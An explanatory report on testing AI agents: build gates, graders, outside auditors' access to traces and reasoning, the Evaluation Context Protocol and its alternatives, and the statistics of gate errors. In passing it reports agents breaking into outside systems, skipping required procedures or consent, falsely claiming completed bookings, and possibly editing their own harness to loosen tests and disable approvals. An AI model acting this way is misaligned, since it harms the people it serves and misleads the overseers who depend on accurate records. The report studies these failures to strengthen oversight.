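# Build gates, third-party auditors and access to audit evidence in AI agent evaluation

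## How agent tests, build gates and outside audits fit together

An AI agent is a language model with tools and a memory that takes actions over several steps. For example, it might look up an account, file a form, message someone and act on the reply. Companies use agents to write code, do research and deal with customers, and they often change an agent's instructions, tools or underlying model. Any change can break something that used to work, so companies test agents before releasing them. Automated tests in the company's software pipeline can block a faulty version. People then review the results and decide whether to release. Sometimes an outside organisation also checks whether the company's claims about its system are true. All these checks depend on records of what the agent did and, where such records exist, why it did it. Developers, auditors and officials disagree about who should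 see these records.

Suppose a software firm sells banks a customer-service agent that talks to account holders, looks up transactions and files disputes over unauthorised payments. The agent runs on a language model that the firm rents from an AI laboratory, which has just released a better model. An engineer at the firm edits one line of configuration so that the agent calls the new model, and submits the change.

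### From a one-line change to a release

Switching to a new model can alter everything the agent does. *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, published by Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, explains that a test of an agent always covers the model and the surrounding software working together. Good results with the old model are therefore weak evidence about the new one.

When someone changes the agent's code, prompt or model, the change first goes to the continuous-integration (CI) runner, a machine that runs tests automatically. The runner starts the agent in a mock-up of a bank's systems and gives it tasks, such as helping a customer who reports a payment she never made or one who wants a refund. A second language model often plays the customer. Because agents behave differently from run to run, testers run each task several times.

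Each try produces a trace, the step-by-step record of messages, tool calls, tool results and changes of state. A grader then marks the run as a pass or a fail, or gives it a score. The grader can be a few lines of code, a person, or an LLM judge, which is a language model that compares the trace with a written rubric. Anthropic's worked example uses both an LLM judge and code to grade an agent handling a refund request. The judge assesses whether the agent showed empathy, explained the resolution clearly and based its answer on the refund policy it had looked up. Code checks that the ticket ended as resolved and the refund as processed. Code also checks the steps the agent took. The agent must have verified the customer's identity, kept the refund to $100 or less and sent a confirmation, all within ten turns.

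If the tests fail, a build gate stops the change. The gate is just a rule in the CI system that keeps a failing version from being merged or deployed, and nobody has to be awake for it to work. Regression tests suit this job well. They check that the agent can still do what it did before, and Anthropic's advice is that nearly 100% of them should pass. (Wattamwar, Anandani and Kakirwar (2026), in *The Evaluation Context Protocol (ECP)*, propose a common interface through which any agent could expose its output and tool calls to such tests.)

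If the new version passes, people usually still have to decide whether to release it to users or staff, and they have to weigh things that pass/fail results leave open. The new model might settle more disputes but cost twice as much per conversation. An evaluator reading traces might have noticed that it sometimes promises customers their money back before the bank has looked into the case, which no test covered. The firm might fix the prompt and run everything again, or start with a single bank. In NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, Patricia Paskov of the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute describes much the same cycle of testing, fixing, retesting and then deciding for AI models.

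Anthropic claims that teams with a good set of tests can move to a new model in days, while teams without one face weeks of testing. Anthropic sells models and gains from quick upgrades, but the claim is plausible because a team without tests has to write them or check by hand. The same applies to a bank that buys the agent. It can quickly check the new version against its own procedures and its legal duties to account holders only if it already has test cases.

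### A correct result by a forbidden route

Graders need the trace because the record of a filed dispute doesn't show whether the agent told the customer what she needed to know. Under Regulation E, a US rule on electronic payments, a bank that requires written confirmation of a spoken complaint must tell the customer so, and give the address, at the time of the complaint. *CXBench* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes two agents that file the same dispute, one with this notice and one without. The bank's records are identical afterwards, but the second customer may never find out that she has to write in.

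Yu and colleagues built 120 customer-service tasks in six regulated fields, ran seven models on them, and graded the end state and the procedure separately. Of the 840 runs, 69% reached the right end state, and only 14% also followed the required procedure. In banking, which was among the worst fields, the published rates imply that 132 of 140 runs ended correctly and 8 of those also followed the procedure.

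These figures depend heavily on an LLM judge. The judge alone rejected 329 of the 466 runs that ended correctly but failed on procedure, and one failed finding of any severity was enough to fail a run. An expert who reviewed 120 traces agreed with the judge 88% of the time, and the judge was slightly more lenient (33 passes to the expert's 27, calculated from the reported rates). So the gap is probably not an artifact of the judge, though the team had used those same traces to tune the judge. Genesys, which sells customer-service software, paid for part of the research and employs one of its authors.

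*BABA-Bench* (Vasudevan, Mehta and Sweeney, 2026) grades agents with a program instead of an LLM judge. It turns 47 real cases of patient advocacy into simulations in which the agent has to get care for a patient by dealing with insurers, clinics and suppliers. The program checks each action, as the agent takes it, for permission and supporting evidence. Across 14 recent models, 921 runs reached every required outcome, but 254 of these (28%) broke a procedural rule. In 164 of the 254, the agent lacked a permission it needed. Across all permission failures, the missing permission was usually the patient's consent. Claude Opus 5 reached all the required outcomes in 81.6% of its runs and passed every check in 52.5%. The true rate of violations is probably higher than 28%, because the grading leaves out 134 conduct rules that require judging the conversation.

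The share of successful runs that contain a violation varies widely across studies. *Beyond Task Completion* (Cao, Driouich and Thomas, 2026) tested three models on airline and retail tasks and found violations in 27% to 78% of reported successes. *Willful Disobedience* (2026) found them in 48 of 58 perfect-score runs (83%) by an older Claude model. These figures depend heavily on what counts as a rule. For example, *Willful Disobedience* counted writing to the customer and calling a tool in the same message, which breaks the agent's instructions but need not affect the customer. The 83% is therefore not the share of customers harmed. Still, the lowest of these figures is above a quarter, and a test of the end state alone would have missed all of these violations.

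The agent's closing message is even weaker evidence. An agent can tell a traveller that it has booked her flight when the database holds no reservation. On the business-software tasks in *CRM-Agent-Bench* (2026), grading only the reply overstated the success of four systems by 10.5 to 11 percentage points compared with also grading the actions and final state.

Checks on the route an agent takes can also fail a good solution. Anthropic reports that Claude Opus 4.5 "failed" a flight-booking test because it found a loophole in the airline's policy that served the customer better than the expected answer. Someone had to read the trace to learn why it had failed.

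Even a complete trace records only actions, so it may not show whether the agent left out the notice because it lost track of the instruction or because it treated the notice as an obstacle to closing the case. Evaluators who want to know the reason read the chain of thought, the intermediate reasoning text that many models write before they answer or act. Traces, chains of thought, test results and the agent's own explanations can all serve as audit evidence, meaning any record offered to support a claim about what an agent did or why. They differ greatly in what they reveal about the developer and its customers, and in how much they should be trusted.

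### Who needs to see what

Back in the imagined release, quite different parties have an interest in the same run of the dispute task. The times below are rough.

| Who looks | What they decide | How fast | What they need to see |
|---|---|---|---|
| CI runner | Whether this change can go forward | Minutes, on every change | Replies, tool calls and end states from a fixed set of tasks, in a form that a program can grade |
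| The developer's evaluators | What to fix, and whether to recommend release | Days to weeks | Full traces of passes as well as failures, results for the old version, the chain of thought where there is one |
| Customer (the bank) | Whether to accept the new version, and for which work | Days with its own tests ready, otherwise weeks | Results on its own procedures, and traces of its own cases |
| Third-party auditor | Whether the developer's claims hold up | Weeks to months | The tests and how the developer ran them, raw results, the system itself; for some questions also raw reasoning and talks with staff |
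| Public authority | Whether someone broke the law, and whether new rules are needed | Months or longer | Records that show who did what and when, with some assurance that nobody has altered them |
| Public | Whether to trust and use the system, and what to ask of lawmakers | No fixed time | Published findings, with a plain account of what the auditor could not examine |

In this table and the rest of the report, a third-party auditor is an organisation outside both the developer and its customers that checks the developer's claims against evidence. Most currently work at the developer's invitation. NPR found no law that requires third-party evaluation of AI models, though the European Union's AI Act recommends it to large developers.

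### The gate, the decision and the audit

The build gate, the release decision and the audit run at very different speeds. A gate may run many times a day, and it only checks whether one version passes a fixed list of tests. The people who decide on a release consider that result along with cost, timing and whatever the tests left out. An auditor examines whether the tests were any good and whether the results support what the developer says about them.

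The Frontier Model Forum, an association of large AI developers, classifies outside assessments by purpose. Assessors may confirm the developer's own work, for instance by rerunning its tests, probe the system with their own methods, or supply expertise the developer lacks. For the bank agent, confirmation could mean repeating the dispute tasks to check the firm's reported pass rate, which requires the exact prompts, the scoring rules and a nearly identical version of the agent. Probing could mean posing as a fraudster who wants someone else's account details, which requires less documentation but more time with the agent. The Forum's members are the companies being assessed, and they hold that assessors should get only "the minimum information necessary" and that outside work complements internal testing without replacing it.

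Some audits are not tied to a model release. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, the nonprofit evaluator METR got access to each participating company's most capable internal models, including their raw chains of thought, and to non-public information about how the company used and monitored AI. METR assessed each company as a whole and intends to repeat the exercise periodically, regardless of release schedules.

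Outside audits of this kind take weeks or months, so a firm that edits its agent every day could not wait for one before each change. The research organisation Transluce plans to spend six weeks on site reviewing OpenAI's internal alignment tests, according to its *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six that will spend four months at OpenAI.

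Auditors come under time pressure when they have to work to a release schedule. OpenAI has let outside teams test early versions of its models before launch since GPT-4, according to its *Strengthening safety with external testing*. But SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests what models can do in biology, got four business days with OpenAI's Astra model instead of the agreed five and reduced the scope of its work, NPR reports. According to AEF-1, a voluntary standard that several evaluators have adopted, an independent evaluation often needs 20 business days or more.

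Much of the dispute over access comes from treating these checks as one thing. A build gate works without raw reasoning, but that doesn't mean an auditor can do without it. An auditor's deep access doesn't show that the next release is safe, because the audit covers only the versions the auditor saw, and the engineer's one-line change may have come later. In the bank example, an auditor at the AI laboratory studies the model but not the software firm's prompts and tools, which also affect whether account holders get their notice.

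### Why access became a public question in 2026

In July 2026 OpenAI agents under test broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Two METR researchers and one from another nonprofit investigated on site at OpenAI, at first for two days and in the end for six, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026), and they had so much material that they handed much of the analysis to AI agents. In September Anthropic promised to embed outside evaluators with access close to that of its own staff doing similar work. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, pledged the same on 12 September, according to Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026). At the end of the month both companies and four others signed a White House document with a looser promise to work with an independent auditor or evaluator. Anthropic's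 *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that METR's access had begun. Six METR employees now have office space and company hardware at Anthropic, Reuters' *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* reports. In November California sued OpenAI, and its attorney general counted the Hugging Face break-in among 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control" at the company, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors, on terms that both Mowshowitz and NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) judged narrower than Altman's pledge.

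## A shared interface between agents and their evaluators

The form of an agent's records currently depends on the software its developer uses. Tests written for an agent on LangChain, a framework for assembling agents, don't carry over directly to an agent on CrewAI, a rival framework. A bank that buys agents from three firms may have to write the same test three times. The Evaluation Context Protocol (ECP) of Wattamwar and colleagues would remove this duplication by standardizing the format of messages between an agent and the software that tests it. They present it as the counterpart of the Model Context Protocol, a widely used standard for how agents call outside tools.

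The idea of a shared interface is older than ECP. *A Protocol-Driven Platform for Agent-Agnostic Evaluation of LLM Agents* describes an interface with only two functions, one that returns the data formats an agent works with and one that runs a task. That platform deliberately covers only what a tester can see and measure from outside, while ECP also has a place for the agent's reasons.

### How a test runs under ECP

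ECP's test program, the runtime, starts the agent as a separate process and exchanges one-line text messages with it. The messages follow JSON-RPC 2.0, an existing convention in which one program sends a method name and some data, and the other returns a structured result. If the agent runs as a web service, the same messages can travel over HTTP.

The runtime first calls the method `agent/initialize`, and the agent returns its name and capabilities. The runtime then calls `agent/step` with an input, such as a customer's message. The agent handles the input as it normally would, possibly making several tool calls, and returns a result. In a longer conversation the runtime calls `agent/step` once per turn, so a test can catch a mistake in the second turn even if the agent recovers by the fifth. Between scenarios the runtime calls `agent/reset`, which clears the agent's temporary state so that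 one test customer's details don't leak into another's case. An agent can also report that it has paused, which would suit a refund that needs a manager's approval, but the specification doesn't yet define how the test should resume.

Each result has three fields that graders can check and one optional field:

- `public_output` is the reply that the user sees.
- `tool_calls` lists the tools the agent used, each with its name and the arguments the agent passed to it.
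- `evaluation_context` is an account, written for evaluators, of why the agent acted as it did.
- `logs` is optional and holds execution logs. No grader reads it yet.

Wattamwar and colleagues chose these fields by working backwards from known kinds of failure and from what existing frameworks could supply. They acknowledge that the list is not based on a theory of agent behaviour, and they expect the fields to change.

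The tester writes the scenarios and checks in a file called the manifest, which can use three graders. The `text_match` grader checks that fixed text or a pattern is present, or that a piece of text is absent. The `tool_usage` grader checks that the agent called a particular tool with particular arguments. The `llm_judge` grader uses an LLM judge and currently works with only one commercial provider, even though the protocol is meant to be vendor-neutral. If any check in the manifest fails, the runtime reports an error and the CI runner stops the build.

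### A refund that breaks the build

In this invented example, a shop's agent may refund damaged goods but must look up the order first. The manifest below has one scenario with two checks and follows the format of a sample in the project's introductory file. Ecosyste.ms' *Evaluation Context Protocol (ECP)* (2026), an entry in an index of open-source software, reproduces that file as it stood in April.

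```yaml
manifest_version: "v1"
name: "Refund checks"
target: "python refund_agent.py"
scenarios:
  - name: "Broken mug"
    steps:
      - input: "The $18 mug in order 4417 arrived broken. I'd like my money back."
        graders:
          - type: text_match
            field: public_output
            condition: contains
            value: "$18"
          - type: tool_usage
            tool_name: "look_up_order"
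            arguments:
              order_id: "4417"
```

Suppose the agent returns this result:

```json
{
  "public_output": "I'm sorry about the mug. I've refunded $18 to your card.",
  "tool_calls": [
    {
      "name": "issue_refund",
      "arguments": {"order_id": "4417", "amount": 18}
    }
  ],
  "evaluation_context": "Item arrived damaged. Damaged items qualify for a full refund."
}
```

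The `text_match` check passes because the reply contains "$18". The `tool_usage` check fails because the list contains no call to `look_up_order`, and that one failure stops the build. The refund was correct, since the mug did cost $18. But the agent relied on the customer's word for the price, and a customer who claimed $180 might have got $180. A test that checked only the reply would have passed this version.

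The same manifest would also let through some bad agents. The `tool_usage` grader matches only a tool's name and arguments, so an agent that paid before looking up the order would pass. So would an agent that looked up the order, learned that it didn't exist and paid anyway, because ECP records the call but not what the tool returned. A good agent can also fail, for example by writing "18 dollars" instead of "$18".

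The shop also can't use this grader to forbid a call. Wattamwar and colleagues list unauthorised tool calls among the failures that break a build, but the grader described in April can only require a call. They leave a grader for prohibited tools, argument limits and step order to future work. Until that grader exists, the shop needs an LLM judge to detect violations of a rule such as "no refund over $100 without approval".

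A more basic weakness is that the agent's side supplies the list of tool calls, and the runtime doesn't watch the tools itself. Evaluation Context Protocol's *ECP Python SDK*, the page for the project's kit for building compatible agents, includes a sample agent that reports a call to a tool named `echo`, but its code just returns the text without calling a tool. The sample is only a demonstration, and a firm testing its own agent has little reason to fake the list. But an outsider who gets the report can't tell a real call from an invented one.

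### Reasons without raw reasoning

The `evaluation_context` field should help an engineer find why a check failed. In the mug example, the agent's stated reason covers the rule on damaged goods but not the order check, so the engineer might look first at the prompt's wording of that check. This is only a lead, since an agent's account of its own reasons can be wrong.

Early versions of ECP called this field `private_thought`, and according to Ecosyste.ms, the project still described it in April as private reasoning for evaluators. By August, Wattamwar and colleagues had renamed it and changed its purpose. The agent should now give a justification that is safe to show to evaluators, and the developer does not have to hand over the raw chain of thought. They argue that companies selling closed models regard raw reasoning as a trade secret and would have no reason to take part if the protocol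 required it.

Current software often falls short of this aim. The project provides adapters, small pieces of code that translate an existing agent's activity into an ECP result, for LangChain, LlamaIndex, CrewAI and PydanticAI. The LangChain adapter captures the model's text and tool calls as the agent runs, while the PydanticAI adapter reads them afterwards from the framework's message history. Each framework exposes reasoning differently, and Wattamwar and colleagues concede that in several cases `evaluation_context` is just captured reasoning text joined together.

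So the field can expose raw reasoning to evaluators, although it was designed to prevent that. It is also free text with no fixed structure, and it has to summarize both the reasoning and the trace while providing evidence about policy. Wattamwar and colleagues consider a proper structure for the field among the most important work remaining, and they plan a way to remove personal data before a report leaves the company. Until then, a firm should read this field before sharing its ECP reports.

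### What else is missing, and how far the project has got

ECP has no way to represent one agent handing work to another. The project's example records handoffs between a planner agent and a writer agent as ordinary tool calls. If the shop's refund agent passed doubtful claims to a separate fraud-checking agent, a failed test would not show which agent had gone wrong. Wattamwar and colleagues plan to add a special handoff message and an identifier for each agent.

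The reports are also unsigned, so anyone who handles them on the way to an auditor could edit them. The plan is to add cryptographic signatures and tie each report to a fingerprint of the manifest, the version of the agent and the models used. The paper also proposes sealed manifests, whose expected answers the runtime can check but the developer can't read. That would make it harder to tune an agent to its tests.

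Wattamwar and colleagues call ECP experimental. They have a working runtime, the four adapters and a tool that checks whether a new implementation answers the three methods correctly. They have no controlled study showing that ECP finds more defects than testing the outcome alone, no evidence that independent implementations work together and no deployment at scale outside their own testing. The studies described earlier checked agents' actions without ECP, so they don't show that this format helps.

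Wattamwar and colleagues propose studies that would fill much of this gap. Researchers would plant known faults, such as an unauthorised tool call or an invented figure, in otherwise working agents and count how many of the faulty agents still give the right answer but fail an ECP check. They would also run one manifest on equivalent agents in several frameworks to see whether the verdicts agree, and measure how much time and money the protocol adds.

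The project is young and had drawn little notice by late April 2026. Its code repository, created in January, then had eight stars and one copy by another user, according to Ecosyste.ms. *Recent updates for ecp-runtime* (2026), from PyPI, the main public store of Python software, lists version 0.2.1 of the runtime in mid-February and 0.2.9 on 25 April. The kit for building agents had reached version 0.10.0 by 18 October.

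The October kit has several features that the August paper doesn't describe. The agent and the runtime now agree on a protocol version, currently 1.0, when they first connect, which is a first step towards the policy on changes that the paper called for. Developers can also record a framework's real response once and replay it in later tests. According to the Evaluation Context Protocol project, an adapter may start returning an empty list of tool calls after a framework update, and every `tool_usage` check then fails as if the agent had got worse. Replaying the recorded response lets developers trace the fault to the adapter. The larger gaps seem to remain, since `evaluation_context` in the October sample is still a sentence of free text and each tool call still has only a name and arguments.

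### Other designs for the same record

Other papers address different gaps in the record. *EIO-Agents* (Bousetouane, 2026) sets rules for how test evidence may lead to a release recommendation. *AGENTEVAL* (Gao, 2026) describes a system built at Alibaba Cloud that runs agents in simulated worlds and keeps its own record of what changed there. *Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness* (Gertler, Novelli and Floridi, 2026) proposes a standard description of the harness, the software around the model that turns it into an agent.

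| Design | What it records | Who can use it |
|---|---|---|
| ECP | The reply, the reported tool calls, the agent's stated reasons and the result of each check | Developers whose agents can return these fields; outsiders who get the report |
| EIO-Agents | Claims about the agent's behaviour, the evidence for each one, and a release recommendation | Evaluators who convert their results to its format; outsiders who also get the evidence can recompute the recommendation |
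| AgentEval | The state of the test world before and after, events, tool receipts, and the versions of agent, task and checker | Testers who can run the agent inside AgentEval's simulated worlds |
| Harness description | The model, its surrounding software and any changes to that software during a run | Anyone who compares or investigates agents, if the developer supplies it |

**EIO-Agents** applies after the tests have run. It turns each finding into a claim that a named behaviour passed or failed at particular points in a run, and the claim must cite evidence. A customer's message does not count as evidence of the agent's behaviour, because it shows only what someone told the agent. A tool's result counts only together with the agent's matching call. Of 110 possible pairings of evidence type and source, 11 count on their own and 3 more count only with such a call. A quotation supplied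 by an LLM judge never counts if it is not in the transcript.

A claim has the status "proven" if it meets three conditions. Code or a person, not a language model, must have decided it. It must cite evidence that shows the behaviour and points to an exact place in the record. And the test must have detected either the behaviour itself or a narrower sign of it that reappeared in every rerun. Meeting these conditions doesn't guarantee that the claim is true.

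The software then assigns one of three release states: PASS, REVIEW or BLOCK. Only a proven failure or a use declared off limits can lead to BLOCK. Lesser problems lead to REVIEW, and the most serious condition decides the overall state. Code can establish that a call is missing, so the refund without an order check could block a release. If a panel of LLM judges agreed unanimously that the agent had misled the customer, the result would be REVIEW at most.

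ECP treats a judge's failing verdict like any other failed check and breaks the build. EIO-Agents is safer against mistaken judges, but it needs people available for review. Bousetouane acknowledges that some serious harms, such as an invented clinical fact, can only be found by judging the meaning of a reply. Those cases would have to wait for a person, and a firm that updates its agent several times a day might build up a large backlog.

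Bousetouane also insists that "unknown is not pass". If the evidence can't settle a check, the claim stays unresolved and is left out of the score, and the record lists which parts of the test plan weren't covered and why. In one reference case, the agent scored 96.1 for resisting hallucination. That score was based on 16 applicable claims, two of which had failed, and excluded another eight because the evaluator itself had malfunctioned. However, by the published formula the release state is PASS whenever nothing triggers REVIEW or BLOCK, so having many unresolved claims prevents a PASS only if the evaluator has set a threshold for that.

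Anyone with the original evidence can rebuild the record and compare its digital fingerprint with the published one. In a demonstration, the software detected a copy in which the recommendation had changed from BLOCK to PASS. The comparison can't show that the evidence came from a real run, and signatures that would identify who issued a record are only planned. Bousetouane works for ProofAgent.ai, which maintains the specification and whose test software produced the reference cases. No independent implementation exists yet to test whether other people interpret the rules the same way.

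**AgentEval** runs the tools itself, so it doesn't rely on reported tool calls as ECP does. Gao begins with a refund agent that reports success, and asks whether the money moved exactly once and whether the agent changed only the authorised order. Unlike an ECP report, AgentEval can answer both questions, at least in its simulated worlds, because it stores the state before and after the run, along with every event and receipt. It prevents the agent from accessing this evidence or the expected answers.

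Gao ran 32 tests with agents on two small models, Qwen3.8 Flash and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, and 30 finished. AgentEval recorded 23 passes, two failures and five unknowns, and a separately written checker agreed in all 30 cases. In all five unknown cases, the agent needed a reply from an authorised person and none arrived. A check of the end goal alone marked those five runs as failures, although an agent that waits for authorisation may be behaving correctly.

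The success rate is 77% if the unknowns count as failures and 93% if they count as passes. Gao warns that such a range isn't always a true bound, because in some of these cases the task rules don't define success. The tests covered only three families of tasks, and Gao's project also wrote the second checker, so the perfect agreement is stronger evidence that the software follows its own rules than that the rules suit other agents.

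A second experiment with AgentEval is more useful for auditors. Gao took results from six runs and made 48 views of the evidence, altering details such as the test version, the run's identity or the files themselves. AgentEval found 36 faults that a simple check for altered files missed. A file can be intact and still belong to the wrong run. When AgentEval finds such a mismatch, it keeps the old verdict as history but blocks its use in current reports. This helps with the common problem of firms using tests of an older agent to support claims about the current one. However, testers have to bring the agent into AgentEval's own environment, which is more work than wrapping it in an ECP adapter.

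**The harness description** answers a simpler question, namely what exactly someone tested. Gertler and colleagues divide the harness into eight parts:

- planning, which breaks a task into steps and decides when to stop
- context and memory
- tools
- standing instructions
- the sandbox, which sets the technical limits on what the agent can reach
- permissions, which decide what it may do without asking
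- checks on its work, including logs
- the runtime, which handles retries and time limits

The sandbox and permissions are kept separate because one can fail while the other works. A refund agent might be securely confined to the shop's order system and still be allowed to pay out $5,000 without approval.

Changing the harness can alter results a great deal. Gertler and colleagues cite a test in which Claude Opus 4.5 solved one of 50 mobile programming tasks in one harness and six in another, though these counts are small. In a stronger comparison, which used 169 programming tasks and changed only the harness, complete solutions rose from 43 to 72.

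Safety results can also change with the harness. After its models broke into outside systems in July, OpenAI reported that the tendency to attack targets outside the assigned scope can be more than a hundred times lower with the harness and instructions it uses for products than in its research setup. This is the company's own preliminary figure from one test. But if it's even roughly right, an auditor who tests a model in one harness learns little about how often it would misbehave in another.

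A description written at release may also go out of date during a run, because some coding agents can edit their own harness. Gertler and colleagues imagine an agent that loosens a test, gives a new tool permission to write files and then switches off that tool's approval step. Each change might look minor by itself, so they want the record to include changes made while the agent runs. They note that the EU's AI Act and laws in Colorado and South Korea require documentation relevant to the harness, but none requires a common record of it. Their eight parts come from experience with coding agents and have not been tested for customer-service agents.

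### The same record in the hands of a CI runner and an auditor

A CI runner can use an ECP report as it is, since the runtime signals whether a check failed. A firm can also have the runtime compare a series of saved reports and stop the build if the pass rate keeps falling, even when the latest version passes most of its tests. Missing signatures matter little here because the firm made the report for its own use.

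An auditor can use the same report and its manifest to see what the firm chose to test and, more importantly, what it didn't. In the refund example, she would see that no scenario has a customer who lies about the price. If the shop gives her access to the agent, she can add that scenario and run it herself. She can also use almost the same manifest on a competitor's agent. A common format would help her most here, because she wouldn't have to build a new connection for every client.

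With only the report, she can't tell whether the agent made the listed calls or what the tools returned. She also doesn't know whether the firm ran the test ten times and kept the best result, or whether the tested version is the one customers now use. Each of the other designs would help with part of this. AgentEval's record would show her what happened to the money, and she could learn from a harness description which software and permissions the agent had. With an EIO-Agents record and its evidence, she could check whether the recommendation follows from the findings.

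Even with all of these, she would still depend on the developer to choose the runs and supply the evidence behind them. She could not read the raw chain of thought unless the developer added it, see how the agent behaves with real customers, or ask the staff why they dropped a test. None of the four designs gives her a right to any of this, or even to run the agent.

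## How a build gate decides, and how often it is wrong

An agent behaves differently from run to run, and a build gate tests only a sample of its possible behavior. The gate can therefore block a good version or pass a bad one by chance. For a simple gate, a short calculation gives the rate of each error.

### Succeeding once and succeeding every time

Suppose an agent succeeds at a task with probability p, and each run is independent of the others. Testers use two measures of what happens over k runs. The chance that at least one run succeeds is pass@k, and the chance that all of them succeed is pass^k:

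`pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k`

`pass^k = p^k`

If an agent succeeds on 70% of its attempts, and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of three succeeds (pass@3) is 97%, and the chance that all three succeed (pass^3) is 34%. Anthropic recommends pass@k for tools where one success is enough, such as a program that suggests several fixes for a programmer to choose from. It recommends pass^k for agents that have to work every time, as most customer-service agents do.

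Wattamwar and colleagues present the same 97% and 34% as a finding of "empirical testing". Their source is a marketing article, *Building an AI Agent Evaluation Pipeline* (2026), in which Digital Applied calculated both figures by putting an assumed success rate of 70% into the formulas, without measuring either on an agent.

Real gaps can be much smaller, because the formulas apply to one task at a time and tasks differ in difficulty. If an agent always solved the same 70% of its tasks and never solved the rest, both measures would be 70%. *The test your agent never took*, a post by the evaluation vendor LayerLens, reports two runs of one model on the same 500 programming tasks, with scores of 70.6% and 72.8%. If every task had been equally hard, the model would have passed about 51% of them both times and 92% at least once. It actually passed 66% both times and 77% at least once. So a team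 can't calculate pass^k from an average score and has to run each task several times to measure it. ECP's runtime doesn't do this yet, though Wattamwar and colleagues plan to add it.

### A gate with 40 scenarios

Suppose the gate for the shop's refund agent has 40 scenarios, each run once, and the current agent passes each scenario with probability 0.95. If all 40 must pass, the agent clears the gate with probability 0.95^40, or about 13%. The gate would block it about seven times in eight even if nobody had changed anything. An agent that passed each scenario 99% of the time would still be blocked about a third of the time.

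The team might therefore allow up to four failures. The current agent then clears the gate about 95% of the time. If someone edits the prompt and the pass rate falls to 0.85, the agent fails three times as often but still clears the gate about 26% of the time.

| Rule | Agent at 0.95 clears | Agent at 0.85 clears |
|---|---|---|
| All 40 must pass | 13% | 0.2% |
| Up to 4 failures in 40 | 95% | 26% |
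| Up to 4 failures in 40, with up to three attempts at the gate | over 99.9% | 60% |
| Five runs of each scenario, up to 20 failures in 200 | 99.9% | 2.5% |

The third rule is rarely written down, but a team follows it whenever an engineer reruns a failed build in the hope that it will pass. This is pass@k applied to the gate itself. If one change in 20 lowers the pass rate to 0.85 and the others do no harm, the gate that allows four failures will block about 37 bad changes and 46 good ones out of 1,000. Engineers who see that most blocks are false alarms will learn to rerun failed builds.

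Running each scenario several times works better. The last row of the table allows the same share of failures as the second but uses five times as many runs, and both kinds of error almost disappear. Repetition also shows which scenarios have become unreliable. If the agent now fails one scenario half the time, a single run will miss the problem half the time, but five runs will all miss it only 3% of the time.

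The calculations assume that every scenario is equally hard. Tolerating failures is more dangerous when some scenarios are harder than others. An agent that always passes 36 scenarios and always fails the other four clears the four-failure gate every time, even if those four are all the scenarios in which a customer lies about the price. A sensible gate would allow no failures on the few most important checks and tolerate failures only on the rest.

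A gate can also have a third verdict. In *AgentAssay* (2026), a version passes only if the whole 95% confidence interval for its pass rate is at or above the required rate, and fails only if the whole interval is below it. Otherwise the result is inconclusive. For example, if the required rate is 85% and an agent passes 45 of 50 runs, the interval runs from about 79% to 96%, so the result is inconclusive. At the same 90% pass rate, the agent would need about 200 runs to pass.

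Digital Applied describes a common gate that requires an average score of at least 0.85 on 50 examples. The agent with 45 passes would clear it. With pass/fail scores, this gate lets through an agent whose true pass rate is 80% about one time in five and blocks one whose true pass rate is 90% about one time in eight. *AgentAssay*'s rule would prevent most of these mistakes, but it would require more runs or manual review of the inconclusive cases.

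### Comparing the new version with the old one

A team can run the old and new versions on the same scenarios and look at the ones where the verdict changed, instead of setting a fixed pass rate. This cancels out the difficulty of the scenarios, because those that both versions pass or both fail don't count.

A task's verdict can change between runs of the same agent. In LayerLens' two runs of one model, 53 of the 500 tasks changed verdict. The published rates imply that 21 went from pass to fail and 32 from fail to pass. It is better to compare the changes in both directions, because a team that looked only at the 21 new failures might think something had broken. If each change were equally likely to go either way, a split at least as uneven as 21 to 32 would happen about one time in six.

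Pairing makes the comparison much more precise. Two runs on separate sets of 500 tasks would typically differ by about 2.8 percentage points by chance. On the same 500 tasks, with this number of changed verdicts, the typical difference is 1.5 points. With 40 scenarios, the typical difference is about 5 points, so the shop could reliably detect a large drop but not a modest one.

Modest declines matter too. In April 2026 Anthropic told Claude Code, its programming agent, to write at most 25 words between tool calls and usually no more than 100 words in a final reply. Anthropic had tested the change for several weeks and seen no loss of quality, according to its *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*. After release, a wider set of tests showed a 3% drop on one test, and Anthropic removed the instruction four days after shipping it. If that means 3 percentage points, a paired gate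 with as many random changes as in LayerLens' example would need roughly 700 tasks, run once on each version, to catch such a drop four times in five. More runs of the original tests might not have helped, since the drop showed up only when Anthropic tried different ones.

This limits Anthropic's advice that 20 to 50 tasks are a good start. The advice is for early development, when a single change often has a large effect, and Anthropic says mature agents may need more tests.

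### Harm too rare for the gate to see

Some errors are unacceptable even if they are very rare, such as sending a refund to a stranger's account. Suppose the agent never does this in n independent runs. If its probability of doing so in each run is r, the chance of a clean record is (1 − r)^n. That chance falls to 5% when r is about 3/n, so a clean record gives a 95% upper bound on r of about 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

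The bound is about 7.5% for 40 clean runs and 1.5% for 200. If the shop pays 10,000 refunds a month, a rate of 1.5% would mean 150 payments to the wrong people. The shop would need 3,000 clean runs to lower the bound to 0.1%.

Even these bounds are optimistic. If the grader catches only half of the wrong payments, the bound doubles to 6/n. And 200 runs of the same 40 scenarios cover only 40 situations, while a fraudster will look for one that nobody tested. Against fraud, making a wrong payment impossible is safer than testing for it. For example, the payment system can refuse to send money to any account other than the one that paid.

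### When the judge is wrong

So far the grader has mostly been right, which is reasonable when code checks for a call to `look_up_order`. An LLM judge is less reliable. Its sensitivity is the share of good runs that it passes, and its specificity is the share of bad runs that it fails. The pass rate it reports includes some bad runs and leaves out some good ones. If a team knows how often each happens, it can correct the rate:

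`true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)`

If a judge passes 90% of runs, with a sensitivity of 0.98 and a specificity of 0.60, the true share of good runs is 0.50/0.58, or about 86%. In 100 runs, the judge would pass about 84 of the 86 good ones and between 5 and 6 of the 14 bad ones, for a total of about 90.

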